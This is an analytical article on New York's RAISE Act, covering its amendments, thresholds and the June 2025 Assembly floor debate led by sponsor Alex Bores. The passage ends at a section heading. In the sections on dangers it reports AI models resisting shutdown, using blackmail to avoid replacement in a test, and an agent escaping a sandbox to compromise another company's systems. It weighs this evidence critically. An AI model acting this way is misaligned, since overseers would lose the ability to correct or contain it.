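# Alex Bores and the New York Assembly Debate on the RAISE Act (June 2025)

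## The bill, the floor debate and the vote

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Both houses of the state legislature passed it on June 12, 2025. Before the vote in the Assembly, the lower house, the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered other members' questions for about 90 minutes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December and negotiated changes to it, so the text that members debated in June differs from the current law.

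The June 2025 bill applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one "frontier model", the most expensive class of model, and had spent more than $100 million on computation for such training. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to write and implement a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model, securing it against theft and reducing the risk that it would contribute to mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. The company would have to publish the plan, with redactions for material such as trade secrets, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale. It would also have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could enforce these requirements by suing for a court order and for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for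 a later one.

According to BillTrack50's *Alex Bores*, Bores is a Democrat who took office in January 2023. He represents a district on the East Side of Manhattan. When he introduced the bill, Pluribus News noted that he has a master's degree in computer science, specializing in machine learning. He worked at the data-analysis company Palantir before he entered politics.

### From the first print to the B print

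Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, with no co-sponsors, and the Assembly referred it to its Committee on Science and Technology. Senator Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, introduced the companion bill in the Senate on March 27. Both bills followed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Bores told Pluribus News that his was "a simplified and streamlined bill" aimed at the same problem.

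New York reprints a bill each time its sponsor amends it, with a new letter after the bill number. Open States' *A 6453*, a public log of the Assembly bill's progress, dates the A print to May 16 and the B print to June 9. On May 29, the Science and Technology Committee sent the bill to the Committee on Codes. Open States' *S 6953* dates the Senate version's A print to June 3 and its B print to June 9.

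| | Original, March 5 | Senate A print, June 3 | B print, June 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit by an outside party | Required | Required | Gone |
| Ban on silencing or punishing employees who report risks | Included | Included | Gone |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the developer's total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Safety plan from a company about to train its way into the "large developer" class | Required before training | Required before training | Gone |
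| Power of courts to reach affiliated companies set up to avoid liability | Included | Included | Gone |
| Court action by private persons | Harmed employees could seek an injunction | Harmed employees could seek an injunction | No private right to sue |

The original print of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required an outside auditor to see unredacted material, list any failures to comply and sign a report, which the developer had to publish. These requirements were still in the New York State Senate's A print six days before the final text appeared. As late as May, Bores was presenting audits and whistleblower protections as part of the bill in *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. So the heaviest cuts came at the very end, in the B print, which also narrowed several definitions, including the kinds of harm that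 count.

The change in the fines raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computation and lowered it for those that had spent more. At exactly $200 million the two rules gave the same result, since the fixed amounts of $10 million and $30 million equal 5 and 15 percent of that sum. Above that level, the reduction grew with spending. A developer that had spent $1 billion on training would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text, compared with $10 million under the fixed amounts.

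MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, counted four key requirements in the original bill and found that amendments had removed two of them, the audits and the whistleblower protections. It reported that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Bores told MultiState that his office believed New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section. That may be right for ordinary employees. "All" is harder to support, because the deleted section also named contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and it protected people who reported a danger even where the company was obeying the law. Less than two weeks after the vote, Bores explained on a radio program how amendments had "curtailed" the measure, in the words of Capitol Pressroom's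 *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

Several accounts of the bill nevertheless describe provisions that it no longer had. The Assembly's press release on the passage still mentioned third-party review, and O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025) reported that the legislation would protect employees and whistleblowers. The B print, the version of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that members debated, contains neither provision. It does mention third parties, for instance in requiring a developer to record its tests in enough detail for them to replicate the procedure, but no clause obliges the developer to let an outsider check its work. The Senate's website may have caused part of the confusion. In the comments under an analysis of the bill by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, readers compared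 conflicting versions of the same definition until one of them realized that the site's full-text link led to an earlier print.

Opponents also complained about the bill's speed and the lack of a public hearing. Mowshowitz, a strong supporter of the bill, dismissed this as nonsense, saying that the bill had been public for months, that it followed the normal procedure, and that bills in New York do not otherwise get hearings. The last claim goes too far, because the state Senate held a hearing to gather responses to another AI bill, the New York AI Act, and published a report on it (New York State Senate (2026) lists Steven Otis, chair of the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, among the legislators connected with it). The final text of the RAISE Act was also only three days old when members voted. But nearly every change in that text narrowed the bill or lightened its requirements,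 so a company that had prepared for the earlier version had little to fear from the later one.

### How a floor debate works

Most bills pass the Assembly without discussion. On a typical day, the majority leader calls up a series of bills "on consent" and the clerk takes the votes one after another. Bills that a member wants to discuss go on a separate debate list. The New York State Assembly (2025) transcript of June 16, four days after the RAISE vote, opens this way, with both lists on members' desks.

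A debate consists mostly of members questioning the bill's sponsor. A member who has a question asks the presiding officer whether the sponsor will yield, meaning take the question. The officer asks the sponsor, the sponsor agrees, and the member asks the question. In the Senate, members repeat this request before almost every question, as the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the transcript of June 12, shows in a debate on gas heating. That bill's sponsor, Liz Krueger, occasionally stopped to confer before finishing an answer. Each senator's questioning time is limited, and the presiding officer told one senator that about 30 seconds of his 30 minutes remained. The Assembly also times its members, under its own limits. After the questions, members may speak for or against the bill. The clerk then calls the roll, and members may briefly explain their votes.

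New York's constitution requires a bill to be on members' desks in its final form for three days before a vote, unless the governor certifies that the matter cannot wait. Amending the RAISE Act again on June 12 would have required another print and another wait, and the Senate would have had to pass the same new text. The legislature had planned to adjourn that day, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*. June 9, the date of the B print, was therefore about the last day Bores could amend the bill and still keep to that calendar.

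### June 12, 2025

On the morning of the Senate vote, the bill was still in that chamber's Internet and Technology Committee. The Senate moved it to the Rules Committee, which approved it 20 to 0, and the full chamber passed it 58 to 1 later that day, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The Assembly's companion bill had gone to the Ways and Means Committee only the day before. That committee sent it to the Assembly Rules Committee, which put it on the floor as Rules Report Calendar No. 656.

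The Assembly then substituted the Senate bill, S6953B, for its own, A6453B, and voted on the Senate bill. Both houses must pass the same bill, so when their texts are identical, the second chamber to act sets aside its own copy and takes up the one that has already passed. The Senate, which had passed S6953B first, had done the same with a string of Assembly bills at the start of its sitting that afternoon. The Assembly's floor vote is therefore recorded under S6953B, and the history of A6453B ends at the substitution.

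Six members, all Republicans, questioned Bores. Jacob Blumencranz pressed him on the bill's limits, particularly why a disaster should need 100 victims to count. Brian Maher asked whether ordinary software such as a spreadsheet could expose its user to penalties. Daniel Norber asked whether other states were passing similar laws and worried that the bill might frighten the public. Mary Beth Walsh raised the case for a federal law and the bill's effect on AI development in New York. Lester Chang could imagine AI in marketing, fashion and animation but doubted that it would kill anyone. Michael Novakhov asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent. Otis, the Democrat whose committee had handled the bill first, spoke in support.

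The Assembly passed the bill by 119 votes to 22. According to Mowshowitz, Democrats voted 95 to 0 in favor and Republicans 24 to 22. By the same count, all 21 Republicans who voted in the Senate supported the bill, and the only vote against came from a Democrat. It is a little odd that Assembly Republicans divided almost evenly on the same text that Senate Republicans voted for unanimously that day. Party discipline does not explain the split, since the bill's 40 Assembly co-sponsors as of June 9 included the Republicans Keith Brown, Michael Tannousis and Josh Jensen.

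The debate probably changed no one's mind, because members had most likely decided how to vote before it began. A bill needs 76 votes in the 150-seat Assembly, and Democrats supplied 95, so the six questioners could not have stopped it even with every Republican behind them. The harder contest had taken place out of public view, over the amendments and in what City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, described as "intense, last-minute lobbying" by tech companies. Mowshowitz reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against the bill. If the 90-minute debate changed any votes, they were among the 46 Republicans, and the record shows no sign of it. The debate does offer evidence of how well Bores understood his subject and which objections his opponents thought worth making in public.

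### The record of the debate

The Assembly keeps a stenographic transcript and a video of each session. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, the bill's official web page, has a tab for both, and Smith & Moses' *Committee Hearings*, an index kept by a private legislation tracker, lists the archived video for Thursday, June 12. The transcript is the authority for who said what, but it includes false starts and half-finished sentences, so members who were thinking aloud can look more confused on the page than they may have sounded in the room. The video also records tone, which helps in judging how sure of himself Bores was but is much less useful for checking a claim about the bill.

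Informal retellings of the debate circulate online and need more care. Some of them exaggerate the exchanges for comic effect, turning rambling questions into foolish ones and mild answers into put-downs. These lines are paraphrases, even though they look like dialogue. Retellings can also get facts wrong. One at first had Bores citing the AI developers' own memos for the claim that compliance would take a single full-time employee. In the transcript he attributes the estimate to "an opposition memo", and readers traced it to Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. The difference matters because Bores used the figure several times that day, and an admission by the companies themselves would have been far stronger evidence than an outside critic's estimate.

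## Which models, companies and harms the bill would cover

The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million in computing costs. To count as a critical harm, a disaster had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in damage. Members who doubted the bill could fairly ask where these round numbers came from. No experiment shows that a model turns dangerous at 10^26 operations, and a disaster with 99 victims is hardly different from one with 100. The bill's broad definition of artificial intelligence started from any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of goals that people have set, and someone who read no further might well worry that it covered ordinary office software.

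A more basic objection is that models are the wrong thing to regulate. In the month of the debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, called them a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target", because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. The scale of training also predicts ability only loosely. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the company xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet assessors did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

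Bores conceded that the numerical thresholds were a choice, but argued that they single out the most extreme risks and the few companies whose models might pose them. If thresholds have to be rough, setting them very high avoids burdening businesses that have nothing to do with the problem, though it may let a dangerous model through. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis gives his case some support, since it found that regulating the uses of AI can be just as onerous as regulating models, and often more so.

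### Frontier models and large developers

In the New York State Assembly's B print, a model trained from scratch is a frontier model only if it passes both the operations test and the cost test. "Compute cost" means the price of the final training run alone, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, as the developer reasonably assesses it. A company that owns its chips therefore has to use market prices even if its own costs are lower. Salaries, data and failed experiments do not count. Leaving out failed experiments is a large omission, since Transformer reports that the big AI companies use a lot of computation on experiments before they commit to a long training run.

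Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Whether the bill covers the model would then depend on the hourly price of a chip.

| Operations used in training | Price per chip-hour | Compute cost | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^26 | $2 | $139 million | Yes |
| Just over 10^26 | $1 | $69 million | No, too cheap |
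| 8 × 10^25 | $2 | $111 million | No, too few operations |

At this chip speed, a developer would meet both tests at the same point if chip time cost about $1.44 an hour. Below that price, the cost test is harder to meet. At $1 an hour, for example, a developer could perform 1.44 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. As computing got cheaper each year, the bill's effective threshold would have risen without any change to the text. This is a loophole if the danger comes from what a model can do, since cheaper chips don't make a model safer, but it is a safeguard if the worry is that the bill would gradually cover smaller companies.

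The definition also covers models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities. Distillation can cost a small fraction of the original training, so a test based on operations alone would miss a small model that is nearly as capable as the larger one. The B print therefore counts a distilled model as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeds $5 million. The original print, on the New York State Senate's website, had no such minimum, so someone who spent a few hundred dollars distilling a frontier model could have produced another one under the bill's definition. The larger model must itself have passed the full 10^26-operation and $100 million tests, so the rule excludes a model distilled from another distilled model.

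The bill's duties apply only to large developers, which are companies that have made a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A company that trains a frontier model from scratch passes that total with its first one, since a single qualifying model already costs that much. A company that only distills other companies' models could make a frontier model for $6 million and still be $94 million short. If each model cost little more than the $5 million minimum, it would need about 20 of them to become a large developer. In practice, the distillation rule mostly brings in the smaller models of companies that the bill already covers.

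Accredited colleges and universities are exempt only for their academic research, and the bill does not cover government bodies. A company that sells all its rights in a frontier model transfers its duties to the buyer. The bill applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but this condition would exclude few models sold over the internet.

### How many models passed the threshold

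When the Assembly voted, one publicly known model had clearly passed 10^26 operations. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identified it as xAI's Grok-3, released that February. Epoch's mid-2025 list put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch labeled the Claude figure speculative and considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 probable. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25.

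With the chip speed used above and a price of $2 an hour, those figures imply compute costs of roughly $640 million for Grok-3, $210 million for Claude Opus 4 and $90 million for GPT-4.5. So xAI was almost certainly a large developer in June 2025, Anthropic may have been one, and OpenAI, on Epoch's central estimate, was not one yet. The estimates are rough. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring computation from benchmark scores, the results were off by an average factor of 2.2, and an underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. Epoch also had no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, the estimates support Bores's claim to be targeting only the largest companies. The threshold was so high that it might have missed one of the companies that members had most in mind. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and Epoch had found 33 models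 at or above that level.

The current number is less certain. Epoch's 2025 report projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. In May 2026, Sexton wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that only "a handful" had passed the threshold, but the memo relied on Epoch's pages from 2025. A more recent Epoch summary lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so this probably reflects how little developers disclose about their newer models. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is between ten and several dozen models.

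The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models, because the same few developers train many of them. Still, the growing number of models weakens the idea that 10^26 marks the frontier. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to handle many more models or raise the threshold over time. Sexton argued for definitions based on capabilities, which officials could update, and the law firm Cravath (2026) lists benchmark performance as one possible measure. Under the B print, no official could change the bill's numbers, so any adjustment would have required another act of the legislature.

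### The spreadsheet

Maher asked whether an Excel user who sorted a list of 500 companies by name would face "punitive liability". Some surnames are more common in certain ethnic groups, so alphabetical order could put, for example, Asian owners at the bottom. Bores said no, because the bill created no new private right of action, Excel's sorting would not meet the general definition of AI, a spreadsheet is not a frontier model, and the bill contained no clauses on bias or discrimination.

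His point about private lawsuits is correct but does not answer Maher's question about penalties, which the attorney general could seek without a private lawsuit.

The point about the definition of AI is right for the example of sorting names, but it would not hold for every use of a spreadsheet. After its broad opening, the definition requires a system to perceive an environment, abstract those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to formulate options. Putting names in order involves none of this. A spreadsheet that fits a trend to past sales and forecasts next month's comes closer to meeting the definition, and one that calls on a built-in chatbot comes closer still. Maher would have had a point if the bill had relied on this definition alone.

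The bill would not cover a spreadsheet's sorting function, which has no training run and so cannot meet the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Even if the spreadsheet contained a frontier model, the duties would fall on the large developer that trained it, not on an office worker who typed in a list of names. Bores touched on this when he mentioned the largest companies, but it could have been his whole answer.

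He was also right that the bill has no provisions on bias. Discrimination on the basis of a sorted list could still be illegal, because the B print leaves all other laws in place, but that was true before anyone proposed the RAISE Act. Maher's hypothetical was therefore easy to answer, and Bores gave more arguments than he needed.

### Critical harm

To count as a critical harm, a disaster must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and the harm must have come about in one of two ways.

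The bill covers harm that arises in one of two ways. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where a human may be fully in charge and the model assists. The second is conduct by the model itself, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the solicitation or aiding of such a crime. Because the bill compares the model's conduct to a human's, a court does not have to decide whether software can intend anything.

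These routes leave large gaps. If a criminal gang directed a frontier model step by step through an attack on a bank and caused $2 billion in losses, the attack would probably not be a critical harm, because it would involve no weapon on the list and humans would be intervening throughout. A prosecutor could use the reference to aiding a crime to argue otherwise. Carnegie Endowment's objection about combined systems is weaker here than it might seem, because the required safety plan has to consider whether combining the model with other software would raise the risk.

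The bill also limits developers' responsibility for harm done by another person. Such harm counts as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a model's help, but the same instructions were in any library, the model might not be a substantial factor. The case against the developer would be much stronger if it had ignored its own tests showing that the model gave expert help with pathogens. The word "probable" could still be hard to apply, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users might expect one of them to try something terrible without thinking it probable that any will succeed.

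### The plane crash

Blumencranz tested the bill's threshold for the number of victims with a hypothetical crime in which a frontier model brought down a plane. The deaths of 87 passengers would not qualify as a critical harm, but the deaths of 110 would. Bores replied that the common law already deals with liability after the event, and that the bill's threshold was meant to tell developers what kinds of disaster they must plan and test for. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said. Blumencranz concluded that the number was "a little arbitrary", and Bores more or less agreed.

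The bill's text supports this distinction. Under the B print, the bill's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so the families of 87 victims could sue as they could before. (In New York, the right to sue over a wrongful death comes from statute, not common law, but this does not affect his argument.) Such a lawsuit might be difficult because the families would have to show who was at fault for an AI model's behavior, and the bill would not have made that easier.

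Bores could have made the better argument that developers have to judge the risk before they release a model, when they can't know how many people would be aboard a plane. A model that can bring down a plane carrying 87 people can also bring down one carrying 110, and the same tests and safeguards apply to both. The threshold matters more after a disaster, in deciding whether a developer must report it. Even then, a crash with 87 deaths could be reportable as evidence that something worse might follow. Serious injuries on the ground also count, so 87 deaths and 13 serious injuries would reach 100.

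The number of victims is also only part of the test. In Blumencranz's example, the model commits a crime, which meets the bill's condition for autonomous conduct as long as no human meaningfully intervenes. Many other crashes that killed 110 people would probably not count as critical harms, such as one where a pilot followed the model's bad advice or one where a saboteur used the model to plan the attack.

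Bores gave Blumencranz no reason for setting the casualty threshold at 100, and later laws set a lower one. The enacted law uses "more than fifty people", wording from the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the follow-up bill that replaced the June text. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the casualty thresholds in current state bills were between 50 and 100.

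| | June 2025 bill | California's SB 53 | Enacted New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Must come from a single incident | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative threshold for damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Are 87 deaths enough? | No | Yes | Yes |

Blumencranz's crash would therefore pass the casualty test in both states today. The enacted law has a lower casualty threshold but is narrower in other respects. The June wording did not require a single incident, so three crashes with 40 deaths each would arguably have added up to a critical harm. The enacted law counts each incident separately, and each of those crashes would fall short. It also replaces the general reference to crimes with a list of murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks, which omits reckless manslaughter.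 But it adds harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which could cover a crash in which no one committed a crime.

The enacted law also changed the definition of a frontier model. It drops the $100 million cost test, so a model trained with just over 10^26 operations at $1 per chip-hour would now qualify, although the heaviest duties depend on the company's revenue. It also counts computation for later fine-tuning toward the 10^26, a question the B print left open. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts it too.

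## Whether the dangers were real and what safety plans would do

Lester Chang did not believe the premise of the bill's definitions, that an AI model might one day help to kill 100 people. After listing commercial uses for AI, he told the Assembly, "But I don't see deaths." The only dangers he recognized were scams and the theft of secrets and money. Michael Novakhov may have had a similar doubt when he asked what problems the bill would prevent.

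Bores gave both men bioterrorism as his main example. He also told Novakhov about models that resisted shutdown and used blackmail. Throughout the debate he cited the developers' own warnings and their calls for regulation.

Chang's view was reasonable. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), a press release from the day of the vote, listed known misuses of American AI models: surveillance in China, scams originating in Cambodia and a "global cybercrime network". Chang's list was similar. Deaths were still a forecast, which the release took from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that warned of biological attacks and loss of control over AI. A few weeks before the debate, Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that, as far as he could tell, no existing product reached the bill's threshold for critical harm. He and Chang disagreed more about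 whether to act before the first disaster than about the present dangers.

The bill also did little about the crimes Chang had in mind, because people direct most scams and the bill's crime provision applied only when a model acted without meaningful human intervention. In the same interview, Bores said that the bill did not make developers consider cyber risk, because "maybe that ship has sailed". His statement was too broad for the text that members debated, which would cover a billion-dollar hack that a model carried out by itself.

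Daniel Norber worried that the bill would frighten the public. He brought up *Terminator 2*, said "we don't wanna scare anybody with this bill", and thought that New York would be admitting a need for protection from biological warfare. Bores said in the interview that when he mentioned his technology background to constituents, they usually thanked him because they were terrified and didn't know what to do. That is one politician's impression of a wealthy, highly educated district, but it suggests that people were uneasy before the legislature acted. Norber's worry was a better criticism of the campaign for the bill than of its text, which is much drier. The Senate sponsor's release referred to "catastrophic risks to humanity", and seven weeks later Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, urged the bill's passage to prevent "AI-Generated Bioweapons".

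### Biological weapons

Bores's strongest evidence came from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, which Gounardes quoted, OpenAI wrote that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. Helping novices would matter more, because experts are few and already know much of what they need, but by OpenAI's account the models could not yet do it.

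Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three weeks before the debate. It had tested the model in a trial that asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had the model scored 63 percent. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require stricter safeguards, called "ASL-3" protections, so it released the model with them in place.

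One of Anthropic's measures used a fivefold improvement as a benchmark, but a group that starts at 25 percent can improve only fourfold, to a perfect score. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, raised this problem and quoted a reply acknowledging that the metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Missing the fivefold mark was therefore not reassuring, and the company was right to look at other tests as well.

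Those tests gave mixed results. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quoted Anthropic's finding that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a bioweapon. But both of the company's new models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding, and on short computational biology tasks Opus 4 did about as well as a model from February. Even someone with a good plan would still have much to do to produce a working weapon. The evidence in June 2025 showed that two leading developers could no longer confidently rule out that a novice with a chatbot could kill 100 people, though it did not show that a novice could do so. That is a fair reason to require testing.

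The developers' calls for regulation are weaker evidence. Before the debate, Bores and Gounardes published a column quoting a developer's warning that the "window for proactive risk prevention" was closing fast, as NY State of Politics' *Assemblyman Bores explains the importance of regulating AI* (2025) reported. The phrase comes from Anthropic's article *The case for targeted regulation*, which a press release on the New York State Senate website also linked to. A company may have commercial reasons to describe its technology as powerful, and support for regulation in general is not support for this bill. Still, Anthropic's call for rules is some evidence against Chang's view that large companies were just trying to sell things.

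### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

The blackmail evidence came from a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

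That 84 percent is the rate in a scenario that Anthropic built to elicit blackmail. The model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. No real engineer received a threat. Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", found no sign of the tendency in ordinary use, and concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to "a major new risk". The model nearly always described its actions openly, but it turned to blackmail more often than earlier models had. Fortune (2025), reporting on the test before the debate, called the setup contrived but said it showed a capacity for unethical strategic reasoning. Anyone who heard about the blackmail only from the Assembly floor could easily have missed how artificial the situation was.

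The shutdown evidence came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. It gave models a series of problems to solve and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. In results from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown.

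This doesn't establish that o3 wanted to survive. Its task was to finish the problems, and it may have treated the script as one more obstacle. That distinction would matter little to someone trying to turn off a model. But a small test with an artificial script is weak evidence about whether a model would resist a clear order from its operator in a serious situation.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines this gap using a larger version of the test, which Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran on 13 models. The paper distinguishes three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that future systems will do so without substantial intervention, and that future systems will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The tests support the first claim, which is the weakest. But the paper argues that for 12 of the 13 models, most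 results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Bores could fairly tell Novakhov that resistance had occurred, but not that it was typical of AI models.

### Evidence since the debate

In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating its new product ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology under its safety policy. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AI's ability to create biological threats "quite significant", and Gounardes and Bores used the remark to promote their bill. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores later cited research in the journal *Science* as showing that models can help non-experts understand how to make risky pathogens. He also cited an exercise in which MIT students without science backgrounds used chatbots to find out, in under an hour, which viruses could cause a pandemic and how to get them. That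 exercise dates from 2023, so members could already have known about it when they debated the bill. None of this evidence involved anyone making a weapon.

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed more. Bores's article could cite only warning signs, such as dark web posts about using Hexstrike-AI, a defensive hacking tool, for crime. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had broken out of a closed testing environment and compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines the incident as a new kind of legal risk.

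The Hugging Face incident matters more than the blackmail test for judging loss of control, because it affected a real company's computers. It killed no one, and it was an intrusion, a kind of harm Chang had been willing to imagine. But Chang had not considered that an AI agent might commit the intrusion without a criminal directing it.

### What a developer would have to do

Under the New York State Assembly's B print, a large developer's work would begin before it deployed a frontier model. It would first have to write and implement a safety and security protocol that did the following:

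- describe reasonable measures to reduce the risk of critical harm;
- describe protections against theft and misuse of the model, including by "sophisticated actors", which Bores explained as hostile states;
- set out in detail how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- make senior staff responsible for compliance.

The testing procedure would have to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model. It would also have to cover whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control, which is the concern behind the shutdown tests.

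The company would then have to put safeguards in place, and it could not deploy the model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores later described this as a ban on releasing models that a company's "own tests" find too dangerous. The bill's ban is stricter, since it would apply even if the tests were too poor to find the danger.

After deployment, the company would have to review its protocol every year and publish any material changes. It would have to notify the state within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, or of facts that made one reasonably likely. The notice would have to include the date, the reasons the event qualified as a safety incident and a short description. The company could not knowingly make false or misleading statements in any of these documents.

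| Document | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| Protocol with the company's redactions | The public, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division |
| Protocol with only the redactions required by federal law | Both state offices, on request |
| Tests and their results | No duty to publish or submit them; the company keeps them until five years after deployment ends |
| Report of a safety incident | Both state offices |

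The B print does not require companies to publish "risk evaluations," though according to the Senate sponsor's press release they would have to publish these as well as protocols. A developer that found a result as striking as Anthropic's 84 percent would have to record it but could keep it private unless it amounted to a safety incident.

Bores told Blumencranz during their exchange about the plane crash that he did not expect companies to plan for every potential use of their models.

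### Who checks the plan

A company would write its own protocol, choose its own tests and decide whether the results were acceptable. Bores admitted this weakness in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, saying that "we are largely letting the companies grade their own homework". He said companies would be constrained by an outside audit and by a legal standard of reasonableness, which a plan that simply dismissed safety would clearly fail. By the day of the debate, the bill had lost both the audit and its protections for employees who reported a danger.

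Publishing the safety plans would still let researchers and competitors notice weak ones, and the attorney general could read nearly complete copies and sue. But a company could carry out a sound-looking plan badly. Outsiders would not see the test results, and the bill would give the attorney general no express right to inspect them, though a lawsuit might force their disclosure. The state would also need people who could judge whether a test was any good. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a partial remedy in the enacted law, an office within the Department of Financial Services that oversees developers and charges them fees to fund its work.

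Unreasonable risk is also hard to define. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, pointed out that testers can't be sure they have found everything a model can do. He calculated that if a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 killed 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one would amount to 100 expected deaths. Current tests can't measure a probability that small, and the bill sets no numerical threshold. Bores relied on the standard of what a reasonable person would do, which courts already apply in other fields. He preferred this to detailed instructions that might be out of date within months.

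The same standard would apply to a company that let anyone download its model, even though the company could not monitor users or withdraw the model afterwards. Labenz thought this might push a company such as Meta to hold back a powerful model. Bores replied that the bill was neutral about how a model was released, and that each company should consider the risks of the method it chose.

Most large developers had already promised to write safety plans, but Bores argued that competition weakens such promises. If one company spends six months on testing and a rival spends three, the rival launches first and takes customers, and the slower company then cuts its own testing. Practice seemed uneven. Fortune reported that Anthropic released its new models with a full safety report, but that critics had faulted Google and OpenAI for system cards that were late or missing. A legal duty would at least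 stop a company from quietly dropping its plan. I think this is the best argument for the bill, since it holds even if the plans are only moderately good.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia can serve as a test of the reporting rule. New York law did not apply to it because the bill never took effect in its June 2025 form and the enacted law does not take effect until January 2027.

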